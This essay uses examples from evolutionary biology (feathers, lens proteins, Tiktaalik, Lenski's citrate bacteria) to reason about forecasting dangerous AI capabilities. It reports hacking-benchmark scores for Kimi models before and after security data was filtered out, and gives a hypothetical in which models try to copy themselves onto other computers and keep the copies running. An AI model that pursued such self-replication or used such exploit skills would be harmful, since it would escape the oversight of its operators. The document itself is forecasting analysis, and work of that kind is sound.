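In 1982 Gould and Vrba could treat feathers only as a likely example of a part first built for another use. They wrote that a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would confirm it. Fossils, mainly from China, have since shown feathers on many dinosaurs that could not fly, although few if any of these species were direct ancestors of birds. In *The origin and early evolution of feathers*, Xu and Barrett (2025) describe four stages that all appeared before birds did, in this order: simple filaments, branched feathers, flat feathers with a central shaft, and the lopsided feathers that modern birds fly with.

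The filaments were probably for insulation, camouflage or display. The long arm feathers are harder to explain because they look so much like wings. *Caudipteryx*, a dinosaur from a flightless group, had arm feathers more than 10 centimetres long. According to *The wings before the bird*, its arms did not meet the minimum physical requirements for powered flight, or even for flapping to help it run up a slope. Talori, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Winged forelimbs of the small theropod dinosaur Caudipteryx* that its arms could have produced small aerodynamic forces during a fast run.

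Other uses, such as courtship or covering eggs, might explain such feathers. They may also have helped dinosaurs flush out hidden prey and then chase it. *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs* describes a test of this idea, in which a robotic dinosaur displayed to grasshoppers. The grasshoppers fled more often when the robot had feathered arms. The experiment shows that the feathers could have worked this way, but it doesn't show that any dinosaur used them to hunt.

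Feathers existed long before birds. If the filaments on pterosaurs (flying reptiles related to dinosaurs) are true feathers, then feathers may go back 245 million years, about 95 million years before *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest known bird. If only dinosaur feathers count, the gap is roughly 25 to 50 million years. Pterosaurs flew on wings of skin, and *Pterosaur melanosomes support signalling functions for early feathers* concludes that their small feathers were no use for active flight. So an animal could have feathers without using them to fly, even if it did fly.

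Other traits of flying birds appeared gradually. According to Xu and Barrett, long, strong arms, a larger brain with more of it devoted to vision, and a faster metabolism all evolved in the common ancestors of *Caudipteryx* and birds. *Caudipteryx* still lacked the rotated shoulder bones of birds' closer relatives. *Transformation of the pectoral girdle in pennaraptorans* suggests that this rotation also began for another reason, such as catching prey or handling a nest, since it occurs in some dinosaurs that could not fly. Alternatively, some sort of flight may be older than the fossils suggest.

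Gliding or flying seems to have evolved several times among these closer relatives, which had most of the parts. *A new paravian dinosaur from the Late Jurassic of North America* favours separate origins in four groups, each surrounded by flightless relatives on the family tree. The first feathers were therefore weak evidence that flight would evolve. Feathers, long arms and rotated shoulders together in one small animal were much stronger evidence, though most animals with that combination stayed on the ground.

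### Lens proteins with other jobs

The lens of the eye needs a lot of protein that stays clear and dissolved while packed densely enough to bend light. *The human crystallin gene families* (Wistow, 2012) traces the origins of these proteins, called crystallins. Alpha-crystallin, one of the main crystallins in humans, belongs to a family of heat-shock proteins, which stop damaged proteins from clumping together in stressed cells. Humans have two versions of it because an ancestral gene was duplicated. One version still protects cells in muscle and other tissues, while the other works almost entirely in the lens.

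Some crystallins still have the function they had before they became lens proteins. In many birds and crocodiles, one of the main lens proteins is also lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that other tissues use in their metabolism. *Contributions of aquatic organisms to understanding the vertebrate ocular lens* (Posner, 2026) says that crystallins gave biologists their first model of a gene with two roles. Every case began with a small step, in which lens cells started to make far more of a protein that the animal already had.

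Nobody could have used these proteins to predict eyes. Another crystallin family has relatives in bacteria, which have no eyes, so the likelihood ratio for finding a member of that family is very close to 1. A lens also does not depend on one particular protein. *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences* notes that eyes with separate origins usually use different crystallins. Someone who understood what a lens requires could have concluded that a shortage of suitable protein would not limit the evolution of eyes. That conclusion fills a gap in Nilsson and Pelger's path, but it does not indicate when a lens would evolve.

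### Whether the word adds anything

Some biologists think the term "exaptation" is useless. Mayer (2015), in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, argues that evolution almost always works by modifying older structures. If a new use for an old structure makes it an exaptation, then every adaptation is one and the term is redundant. Mayer's example is the penguin's flipper, which was once a wing and before that a dinosaur's front leg. Selection reshaped it for its new use at each stage, so the flipper's solid, flattened bones are ordinary adaptations for swimming. Mayer would call this history "sequential adaptation" and objects that "exaptation" suggests causes other than selection.

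Larson, Stephens and colleagues raise a more practical problem in *Exapting Exaptation*. Most features serve several purposes at once, and the balance between them shifts, so there is often no moment when the old use ends and the new one begins. The team also found that evolutionary biologists seldom use the term "exaptation", and that its use relative to "adaptation" had been declining since 1997.

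Thanukos defends the word because it makes people ask how a feature began, and says that most complex features are layers of exaptation and adaptation. Feathers, for example, probably began as insulation, later helped with flight and steering, and then became a way to attract mates. The extra length of a male barn swallow's tail feathers is an adaptation for attracting mates, although the feathers themselves are much older. Gould and Vrba had made the same distinction, and said that an exaptation would usually acquire "secondary adaptations" for its new role, so their account also covers Mayer's flipper.

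Mayer is probably right that biologists could manage without the word. But a forecaster still needs to distinguish features that their present use explains from features that it doesn't. Warmth or display is enough to explain feathers on a flightless dinosaur. A keeled breastbone with huge flight muscles would be harder to explain without flight, so it would be much stronger evidence.

Historians of technology have taken up the term more eagerly. Larson and colleagues mention the magnetron, which produced microwaves for radar and later for heating food. They would keep "exaptation" for cases like this, in which someone deliberately gives a thing a new purpose. That would exclude feathers, so the broader definition is more useful here. But their point about purpose matters for forecasting, because a protein can go without a new use for hundreds of millions of years, whereas engineers look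 for new uses for what they have.

### When a part with another use is evidence

Suppose a capability needs three parts, each of which has some other use. Each part occurs in half of all lineages, independently of the other two, and when all three are present, the capability follows in 40% of cases. Before anyone checks for the parts, a lineage has a 5% chance of gaining the capability (one eighth of 40%). Finding one part raises that chance to 10%, a second to 20%, and the third to 40%.

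The parts are often not independent. If the same cause produces all three, so that they always occur together, finding any one of them is enough to raise the probability to 40%, because the other two must also be present. A single part is therefore better evidence when its cause tends to produce the others.

The remaining 40% depends on whether anything brings the parts together. For engineered capabilities, if someone knows how to combine the parts, most of the uncertainty is about effort and cost. If nobody does, a full set of parts may sit unused for a long time.

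It also matters whether anyone gains from combining the parts. *Molecular phyloecology suggests a trophic shift* points out that many animals glide, but only insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats have evolved powered flight. Flapping takes far more energy than gliding, so it probably evolves only where the benefit is large, for instance in escaping predators. In engineering, the gain may go to someone other than the person who built the parts, as when radar technology was later used in microwave ovens.

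### Hacking skill from general training

AI developers train models on broad mixtures of text and tasks, and the models often acquire skills that nobody asked for. Hacking is a good test case because the skills it requires all have other uses. To break into a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it, write programs, and keep trying when an attempt fails. Programmers pay for each of these abilities, so AI developers would improve them even if nobody wanted to hack anything.

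The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a rare comparison of training with and without security-related data when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) across hundreds of kinds of task. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew with this training. Before the release, the company removed security-related data from the additional training and kept the general coding tasks.

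It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains the test. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for all three versions:

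| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without it | 81% |

The removal doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points the unfiltered version had gained over K3, or about five sixths. Scores near 100% leave little room for differences to show. On the logarithm of the odds of success, a scale that allows for this, the released model kept nearly three quarters of the gain.

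It is unclear whether Moonshot trained the skill deliberately. Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, and that the ability came from broad coding data. But Moonshot traced it to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Some of those tasks may have been defensive, but a company that rewards a model for solving security tasks can expect it to get better at security. The 90.5% is therefore partly the result of direct training, and the 81% is better evidence of what general training can produce.

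Even the 81% is not purely a by-product. The filter may have missed some material, and K3 had presumably read plenty about security before the extra training began. NIST, the US standards agency, had found that K3 could already attack small, weakly defended company networks when directed to and given initial access. It completed a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The comparison indicates that better general coding can greatly improve a model's hacking once the model has the basic knowledge. It does not show whether a model that had never read about security would learn to hack.

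Surge AI, a data company, produced a clearer example of a by-product when it trained an existing model on office work such as document handling, spreadsheets and web research. None of the tasks involved coding, but the model also improved on software-engineering tests. It could already program, so the training probably improved skills that both kinds of work need, such as planning or using tools.

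Skills don't always carry over like this. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that coding agents trained only to fix reported bugs do not reliably get better at writing tests or building software libraries, although those tasks are much closer to bug-fixing than spreadsheets are to code. The breadth of the training may explain the difference, since Moonshot and Surge AI both used a wide mixture of tasks. If so, the parts of a capability tend to develop together under broad training, and progress on one is a reason to expect progress on the others. Progress on a skill trained narrowly is little evidence that related skills have improved.

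Hacking also meets the other two conditions. Combining the parts takes no new invention, because a programmer's agent already reads code, runs it, looks at the result and tries again, and an attacker needs the same loop. Criminals gain from the combination, but so do defenders, who can use the model to find flaws in old software that nobody has checked. A general improvement in coding agents is therefore strong evidence that hacking ability has improved, even before anyone tests for it. The evidence is weaker for the complex virus work discussed earlier, because some of its parts lie outside the model.

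Combining parts is also much faster in a model than in an animal. Feathers and rotated shoulders came together in one lineage over many generations of selection. The skills needed for a hacking attack are already in the same model, and a user can combine them by asking. The parts may therefore appear very shortly before the full capability does.

Developers sometimes offer reassurance by saying that they never trained a model for a dangerous skill. Suppose developers did not aim for the skill in 60% of the models that have it and 90% of the models that lack it. Learning that a developer did not aim for it then has a likelihood ratio of two thirds, which lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to only 40%. The 60% is a guess, but the figure should be high for any skill whose parts are all useful for ordinary work. Moonshot even tried to remove the skill, and the released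 model still solved 81% of the tasks. The company learned how little its filtering had achieved by testing the finished model.

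## Transitional forms and the direction of change

In biology, a *transitional form* combines features of an earlier group and a later one. For example, a feathered dinosaur with long arms and rotated shoulders shares some features with earlier dinosaurs and others with birds. A transitional form need not be a direct ancestor of the later group. Biologists can almost never identify a direct ancestor from fossils, because a species and its close cousins look much alike and most species have left no known fossils.

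A fossil species can show what an animal's ancestors were like even if it was only a relative of those ancestors. Ahlberg and Clack (2006), in *A firm step from water to land*, apply this reasoning to the origin of *tetrapods*, the vertebrates with limbs. Suppose that one fish branched off the line leading to tetrapods and a second fish branched off later. If both have strong, limb-like front fins, the simplest explanation is that the ancestors of tetrapods had them too, at least between the two branching points, because otherwise the two fish must have evolved them separately. Ahlberg and Clack object to the phrase "missing link" because it puts too much weight on a single fossil. Much of the evidence comes from comparing a fossil with related species.

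### Hindsight in the definition

Nobody can call a form transitional without knowing the later group. The fossil fish *Tiktaalik*, which lived roughly 380 million years ago, had sturdy front fins and an unusually large number of vertebrae, which had barely turned to bone. Tetrapods have limbs that resemble the fins but no such backbone, so the fins now seem important and the backbone looks like an oddity. An observer at the time could not have told which of the two foreshadowed later animals. As with eyes, false alarms are also easy to miss in hindsight, because biologists have less reason to study fish whose sturdy fins led to nothing new.

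One advantage of forecasting an engineered capability is that forecasters can describe it before it exists and compare present systems with the description. But the description may be wrong. Someone in 1850 who expected aircraft to flap their wings would have counted better flapping machines as transitional forms and paid too little attention to engines.

### The search for Tiktaalik

Palaeontologists found *Tiktaalik* by working out where such an animal ought to be. According to a biology textbook from Macmillan, the fossil record contained no land-dwelling vertebrates from before 385 million years ago, but recognisable amphibians had appeared by 365 million years ago. Neil Shubin and Ted Daeschler therefore wanted rocks about 375 million years old. They also wanted river sediments, the most probable setting for the transition, in a place that no fossil hunter had explored. Shubin told the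 Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that the idea for the dig came from an undergraduate geology textbook. A map in it showed rocks of the right age at the surface in the Canadian Arctic.

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Tiktaalik* recounts that two field seasons produced only well-known kinds of fish. The team planned one last trip, in 2004, and found the animal it was looking for:

| Part of the body | Like a fish | Like a tetrapod |
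|---|---|---|
| Head | Well-developed gill arches | A neck, a long snout, no bony gill cover |
| Front fins | Fin rays at the edge, no digits | Strong bones matching those of the arm and wrist, with mobile joints |
| Trunk | Bony scales all over | Large, overlapping ribs |
| Hips | No bony joint with the backbone | Larger hip bones than in related fish |

The outer bones of the front fin could flex gently upward, as they would if the animal were propping itself up. But Ahlberg and Clack point out that these were still fin bones, separated from fingers by a large gap. They infer that the fin's use changed before its structure did. Someone checking only for fingers would have found no progress, even though the animal had become much better able to push itself up off the bottom.

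The search was a test because it could have failed, though the prediction was less risky than it sounds. Palaeontologists already had two partial skulls and part of a backbone from *Elpistostege*, a similar Canadian fish of about the same age, and had long recognised it as an intermediate. The team also knew what had lived before and after the gap. Forecasters have to predict beyond the last known point, which is much harder than filling a gap between two known points.

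Finding nothing would have been weak evidence against the idea. Suppose a few seasons in one rock formation had a 10% chance of finding an intermediate if intermediates existed. Failure would then have been 90% probable if they existed and certain if they didn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Success was much stronger evidence for the idea, because it was close to impossible unless intermediates existed.

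### Older footprints from Poland

In 2010 palaeontologists described footprints about 390 million years old from Zachełmie Quarry in Poland, some with digit marks. Qvarnström, Szrek and colleagues (2018), in *Non-marine palaeoenvironment associated to the earliest tetrapod tracks*, dated them to about 14 million years before the earliest definite tetrapod bones. The tracks are also about 5 million years older than *Panderichthys*, the earliest known member of the elpistostegids, the group of fish that includes *Tiktaalik*. If tetrapods made the tracks, animals with digits were walking roughly 10 million years before *Tiktaalik* lived, so *Tiktaalik* cannot have been their ancestor.

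In that case both groups have long "ghost lineages", periods when they must have existed but from which nobody has found their fossils. In National Geographic's *Fossil tracks push back the invasion of land by 18 million years* (the figure reflects earlier dating), Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki, one of the discoverers, suggests that the fish may have moved before the tetrapods into places that preserve bones well. Fish bones would then appear earlier in the record than tetrapod bones, even though both groups were already alive.

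Some researchers doubt that tetrapods made such early tracks. *Trackways Produced by Lungfish During Terrestrial Locomotion* found that living lungfish leave trails resembling some Devonian ones that palaeontologists had credited to tetrapods. Many of those Devonian trails lack distinct digit marks. Qvarnström and colleagues reply that the Polish tracks do include digit marks, that the animals walked on four feet, and that their bodies left no drag marks. Critics had also objected that the site was a shallow sea. The team found plant roots, ancient soils and cracks from drying mud, and concluded that the animals had walked in short-lived lakes on a coastal plain. This answers the objection, but a fish that could cross land might have used such lakes too, so the identification depends mainly on the shape of the prints.

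Further support came from Australia. Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*, describe clawed footprints between 354 and 359 million years old. Claws are typical of amniotes, the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals, so the amniotes' last common ancestor must have lived by about 359 million years ago. The line leading to tetrapods had separated from lungfish by about 415 million years ago. Genetic comparisons place the last common ancestor of all living tetrapods 37% of the way back from the first of these dates to the second:

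359 + 0.37 × (415 − 359) ≈ 380 million years ago.

On this estimate, the ancestors of today's amphibians and reptiles were already diverging at about the time of *Tiktaalik*, so limbs must be older still. Long and colleagues treat the date as the middle of a wide range. Two of them, Niedźwiedzki and Per Ahlberg, also worked on the Polish tracks, but the calculation does not use them, so it is a fairly independent check.

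The inference about anatomy still mostly holds, because it depends on where the fish branch off the family tree, not on when the specimens died. *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates* still uses *Tiktaalik* and its relatives as intermediates between fin and limb. However, Swartz (2012) argues in *A Marine Stem-Tetrapod from the Devonian of Western North America* that early relatives of tetrapods often evolved similar features separately. This complicates the inference, because two fish may share a feature that their common ancestor lacked.

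The team assumed that the transition took place between 385 and 365 million years ago, but the Polish tracks suggest that limbs had appeared before then. The team still found its animal because close relatives of the first tetrapods lived on for millions of years. A successful prediction can therefore rest on a false assumption. The find is strong evidence that fish with this mixture of features existed, but much weaker evidence of when limbs first evolved.

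### Growing organs and shrunken ones

A half-developed organ may be developing further or shrinking. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin called an organ "nascent" if it could develop further and "rudimentary" if it was the remnant of something larger. Selection could not have enlarged the kiwi's useless wing to its present size if a smaller wing would have been even less useful, so Darwin concluded that the wing had shrunk.

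This reasoning does not settle the case of the penguin, whose wing works very well as a fin. Darwin thought it was probably a reduced wing with a new function, but he admitted that it might represent an early stage of the wing. The penguin's closest living relatives, the albatrosses and petrels, provide better evidence than the wing itself. They can fly, so the simplest history is that the penguin's ancestors also flew and later lost the ability.

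Darwin became more careful about this problem over time, as the comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows. In 1860 he wrote that "looking to the future, we cannot of course tell" whether a part is nascent. By 1872 he had replaced this with the remark that we can judge only by analogy whether a part is capable of further development. A new interpretation of the same anatomy also led him to reverse the direction of change in one of his own examples. In 1866 and 1869 he described the thread-like limbs of the South American lungfish as apparently nascent. In 1872, after the zoologist Albert Günther proposed a different view of their structure, Darwin called them probable remnants of a fin.

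Living birds also have many grades of wing. Some ducks only flap their wings along the water, penguins swim with theirs, and ostriches use theirs as sails. In the chapter of the *Origin* reproduced by TalkOrigins, Darwin warned against reading these as the steps by which birds came to fly, since all of them may have resulted from disuse. These wings show only "what diversified means of transition are possible". The same caution applies to the series of living mollusc eyes that runs from patch to lens.

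A relative of *Tiktaalik* shows how easy it is to misread the direction of change. *A new elpistostegalian from the Late Devonian of the Canadian Arctic* (Stewart, Lemberg and colleagues, 2022) describes *Qikiqtania*, a fish about 75 centimetres long found in slightly older rock 1.5 kilometres from the *Tiktaalik* site. Its upper fin bone lacks the ridges where muscles for propping up the body would attach, and the fin suits swimming better than walking. Someone who compared only these two fish would probably mistake the smooth bone for an early stage that *Tiktaalik* later improved on.

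The ancestors of *Qikiqtania* probably had such ridges and lost them when they returned to open water, since fish that branched off earlier already had them. Stewart and colleagues inferred this from a family tree based on 125 features across 13 kinds of animal. They have only one specimen, but they doubt that its smooth bone is a sign of youth, because related fish have the ridges even when small. A lineage close to the first tetrapods was apparently becoming less suited to walking.

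### A half-working ability in a series of AI models

These cases suggest three tests for a supposed intermediate: whether anyone predicted it, whether it falls in the right order, and whether independent evidence shows the direction of change. In a hypothetical example, the target capability is for an AI model to set up copies of itself on other computers and keep them running for months without human help. No model in the series can do this. Testers give each model 100 attempts at a partial version of the task, getting one copy to run for an hour.

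| Model | How the developer made it | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained from scratch | 8 |
| 2 | Further training of Model 1 | 27 |
| 3 | Further training of Model 2 | 46 |
| 4 | Trained from scratch by a new method | 44 |

The partial ability in Model 4 may be growing, stalled or fading, and the score of 44 is compatible with all three. The drop of 2 from Model 3 does not show which is true, because two equally good models would differ by 5 or more about half the time by chance.

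Suppose that before anyone tested Model 3, one analyst thought the ability was growing and gave a 60% chance to a score between 38 and 55. A colleague who thought it had stalled gave that range 10%. A score in that range would favour growth by a likelihood ratio of 6. If the first analyst had instead waited for the result and would have called any score a step forward, the score could not have been evidence for or against growth. Forecasts of AI time horizons can pass or fail in the same way if people publish them in advance. However, a successful prediction for Model 3 would support growth under the old training method and be much weaker evidence about Model 4.

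Models 1 to 3 form a line of descent because the developer built each from the one before, whereas Model 4 only came out later. Its method may have reached its limit at 44, or may have only just begun to improve. The stages at which the models fail provide another check. If the task is to rent a computer, copy the files, start the program and recover from crashes, failures should move toward the later stages as the ability grows. If Model 4 recovers well from crashes but often fails to rent a computer, it has developed differently from the earlier models, and their history is a poor guide to what it will do next.

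The first recorded success may also come long after the first real one, as it did with tetrapod bones. If testers devised the test only after Model 2 came out, the ability would seem to begin with Model 2. They can correct this by testing Model 1 if the developer has kept it. But another company may have an unreleased model that already has the full capability, and testers can't correct for that. Model 3 would then resemble *Tiktaalik*, a genuine intermediate that appeared too late to warn of the first arrival.

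Darwin expected nascent organs to be rare among living animals, because better versions would have replaced them. In AI models, a partial ability should usually be assumed to be nascent, since most abilities have improved from one generation to the next. This assumption is less safe for abilities that developers are trying to remove. Darwin's argument that useless organs are remnants doesn't carry over well either. Broad training can produce a partial skill as a by-product, so a skill that earned no reward in training need not be the remnant of a better one.

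Saved copies from different points in Model 4's training would be better evidence. If their scores rise from 15 to 30 to 44, the ability is growing. If they reach 44 early and stay there, it has stalled, at least under that training method. If they climb to 70 and then fall to 44 when the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, the ability is fading in the sense that the model uses it less, though the skill may be intact and further training might bring it back.

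## Preparation that performance does not show

Saved copies of a model can show whether a partial ability is growing, but only if there is a partial ability to measure. Sometimes a model scores zero on every test while changes that the tests don't detect bring success within reach. Biologists use the term *potentiation* for earlier changes that make a later gain reachable without producing it. The best-documented case is in bacteria that spent 15 years surrounded by a food they could not use before they evolved the ability to use it.

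### Twelve flasks and an unused food

In 1988 Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the routine. Each day the laboratory moves 1% of every population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose. The bacteria double between six and seven times, use up the glucose and stop growing until the next transfer. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample, which it can revive years later.

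The liquid also contains citrate, about 12 molecules for each molecule of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this to a 1950 recipe, which included extra citrate because it helped penicillin kill bacteria in an unrelated procedure. Later laboratories kept the recipe though they didn't need so much citrate. *E. coli* can break citrate down inside the cell, but it cannot take citrate in when oxygen is present. Microbiologists treat this inability as a defining trait of the species.

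By generation 31,500, about 15 years into the experiment, a few cells in one population could use a little citrate. By generation 33,000, their descendants used it so well that the population grew several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability after more than 60,000 generations.

### Replays from the freezer

The successful population may have been lucky, with a very rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations may have prepared the population. Blount tested this by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages. If luck were the whole explanation, old and recent samples should produce citrate users equally often.

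Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain or 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) report in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* that the replays used 270 clones in all and produced 17 citrate users. All 17 came from clones of generation 20,000 or later.

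The original strain may have been capable of the mutation from the start, even though none appeared in 8.4 trillion cells. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in *n* trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that limit is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell, so the mutation would have been extraordinarily rare.

By generation 20,000 the population had split into three branches, one of which later produced the citrate users. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones from that branch succeeded, compared with 4 of the 152 from the other two. If the branches had been equally prepared, about two or three of the 12 successful clones would have come from that branch. Blount and colleagues inferred at least two preparatory mutations, one that all three branches inherited and another that arose only in the successful branch.

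None of the prepared clones could use citrate before the replays, and the team knew of no other trait that distinguished them. A growth test on citrate would have shown no growth at generation 30,000, just as on the first day.

### From a silent gene to a working one

Blount and colleagues divide the history into potentiation, the first appearance of the ability, and its refinement. The ability first appeared when a cell copied a stretch of about 2,900 DNA letters, placing a gene for a citrate transporter beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. *E. coli* already used this gene when growing without oxygen, so the gene was an exaptation.

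The new ability was very weak. When the team inserted one copy of the rearranged gene into a prepared strain, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and then grew erratically. In Lenski's experiment, the next transfer always came within 24 hours. Even so, the insertion gave the strain a 1% advantage over its unmodified parent. Extra copies of the rearranged gene and a mutation that switched on a second transporter later improved the ability. The citrate transporter exports succinate in exchange for citrate, and the second transporter brings the succinate back.

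To find out what the preparation had done, the team gave many copies of the rearranged gene to the original strain and to one clone from each branch. All four could then use citrate, but the clone from the successful branch grew fast while the other three grew slowly and unreliably. The same addition therefore had a much larger effect in a prepared cell.

Nineteen citrate users from the replays had evolved the trait through many different mutations. Eight had duplicated stretches of DNA with different boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near the transporter gene. This variety is evidence against the possibility that the preparation had made one particular stretch of DNA more likely to be duplicated, though the team did not rule out that some earlier mutation had made rearrangements more common.

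### Citrate users within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, at the University of Idaho, challenged this account in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016). They wondered why Lenski's bacteria had needed 15 years when another researcher had accidentally obtained a citrate user in a few weeks in 1982. In some flasks, they provided only citrate as food. In others, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six doublings, then left the bacteria with the citrate for a week instead of a day.

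Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained 46 citrate users, some within 12 generations. Counting in generations exaggerates the speed, because 12 generations took two weeks and the cells spent most of that time not dividing. But Lenski's original strain also produced citrate users, in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks. Five of those six flasks contained glycerol, and only one contained glucose, as in Lenski's experiment. The team sequenced the genomes of four citrate users, all from another strain, and found the same general kinds of mutation as in Lenski's. They concluded that Lenski's experimental conditions caused the long wait.

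Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, add that Lenski happened to choose a strain that cannot recover succinate because of a damaged gene. The other common laboratory strain, K-12, has a working version of the gene and needs only the citrate transporter. They put the chance of both mutations arising in Lenski's strain at roughly 1 in 10¹⁴, and estimate that the experiment had produced about 10¹⁴ cells by generation 33,000. On these figures, chance alone would produce about one success by that point.

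The damaged gene is a good explanation for part of the delay. It does not explain the results of the replays, because every clone descended from the same damaged strain, yet clones from one branch succeeded about eight times as often as clones from the others.

Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, calls the debate "more about semantics than science", and the word "contingency" does cause some of the disagreement. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that people use the word both for an unlikely event and for an event that depends on an earlier one. The Idaho experiments show that citrate use is not unlikely when bacteria have little else to live on. The replays show that citrate use depended on earlier mutations under Lenski's conditions. These findings are compatible, but they do not show what the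 earlier mutations had changed.

### When the first step was worth taking

Leon and colleagues approached this by measuring how useful the first step would have been at different times. They inserted a single working copy of the transporter gene into the original strain and into clones from many points in the population's history. Each modified strain then competed against a nearly identical one without the working copy. For the lineage that led to citrate use, they estimated these effects on fitness:

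| Period | Effect of the first step | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original strain and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The first step was probably slightly beneficial at the start, though its effect in the original strain alone was close to the smallest the method can detect. But in those early generations, many other mutations gave at least as large a benefit by improving growth on glucose, and they arose more often. A cell that had just gained a weak ability to use citrate would probably have been outcompeted before a second mutation could make that ability efficient. By generation 29,000, most of the large improvements on glucose had been used up, and the first step gave a larger benefit than a typical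 successful mutation.

In between, the lineage moved away from citrate use. For roughly 10,000 generations, the first step toward it would have been harmful, even though the bacteria were steadily getting better at living on glucose. Hidden preparation can therefore be lost as well as gained, and neither general improvement nor a constant score of zero on the target shows which is happening.

The mutations that restored the benefit probably spread for other reasons. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, studied one that helps cells feed on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. Its effect on acetate use had nothing to do with eating citrate from outside the cell, yet removing the mutation from the earliest known citrate user made the new ability very harmful. Once citrate use became efficient, the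 mutation became a handicap, and later mutations more than undid its effect.

Quandt and colleagues detected the acetate mutation at generation 25,000, but by generation 30,000 it had fallen below their method's detection limit of about 1% to 5% of cells. The branch that would soon transform the population was then a small minority, so measurements of the average cell would mostly have reflected its competitors.

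### Waiting time depends on selection

Leon and colleagues accept that citrate users appear quickly under starvation. When citrate is the only food, a cell that uses it poorly still outcompetes one that cannot grow at all. The first step toward using citrate is therefore beneficial in any genetic background, and no mutations that improve growth on glucose compete with it. Preparation makes little difference here, which is why the Idaho experiments could not detect it.

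A simple formula shows how much selection matters. If M new first-step mutants arise per generation and a fraction f of them take hold, then

expected wait ≈ 1 / (M × f) generations.

A standard approximation in population genetics puts f, the chance that a mutant lasts, at about twice the mutant's advantage when that advantage is small. With an advantage of 1%, f is about 0.02, so about 50 mutants have to arise for every one that lasts. If the step is harmful, f is close to zero. If only citrate users can grow, f may be close to 1, and the wait is then about 50 times shorter than with a 1% advantage, even if mutations are no more frequent. The approximation ignores competition from better mutations, which lowers f further in Lenski's flasks.

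The time it takes for citrate use to evolve therefore depends on the conditions. A change in the feeding schedule produced citrate users in half the flasks within nine weeks, whereas only one of Lenski's 12 populations evolved the ability in 30 years. Someone who had watched only Lenski's populations might have predicted another long wait.

The same caution applies to a dangerous capability that no AI developer has trained for. Its absence from many models is evidence about how often ordinary training produces it, but much weaker evidence about how long it would take someone to produce it by rewarding a model for it directly. A forecast needs to cover both, as well as the chance that someone will try.

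### Sudden gains in AI training

A neural network's performance can also stay flat for a long time and then improve abruptly. In *grokking*, a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for thousands of training steps, and then starts getting them right. Some apparent jumps are artefacts of scoring, but researchers who looked inside networks that grok found changes that had begun well before the jump.

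Howe credits Barak and colleagues (2022) and Nanda and colleagues (2023) with establishing this hidden progress. Nanda's team worked out how a small network did a kind of clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. They could then measure how much of that method had formed while the network was still getting new problems wrong. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that language models suddenly learn to continue repeated sequences after forming an internal mechanism that attends to the preceding token.

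These *internal progress measures* mostly described runs that had already finished. Howe objects that nobody had scored them as forecasts, which requires using them to predict a skill before it appears, recording how early each prediction came, and counting the false predictions in runs where the skill never appears.

### Equal accuracy, unequal notice

The earlier example about lead time came from Howe's main experiment, which used 30 two-layer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that differed only in their random starting points. The internal precursor was attention to the preceding token, and its alarm went off when that attention passed a set level. This happened a median of 975 steps before the copying skill arrived, or about 15% of the time the skill took to arrive, compared with 50 steps for a rule based on training error. For both rules, the rank correlation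 between the time of the alarm and the arrival of the skill was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical.

Howe chose the error level for the second rule with hindsight, to give it its best chance, but in the worst case its alarm still came 25 steps after the skill had appeared. Howe had planned to compare the rules on ranking alone, and reports that this was a mistake because a rule can rank well even when its correct alarms come too late.

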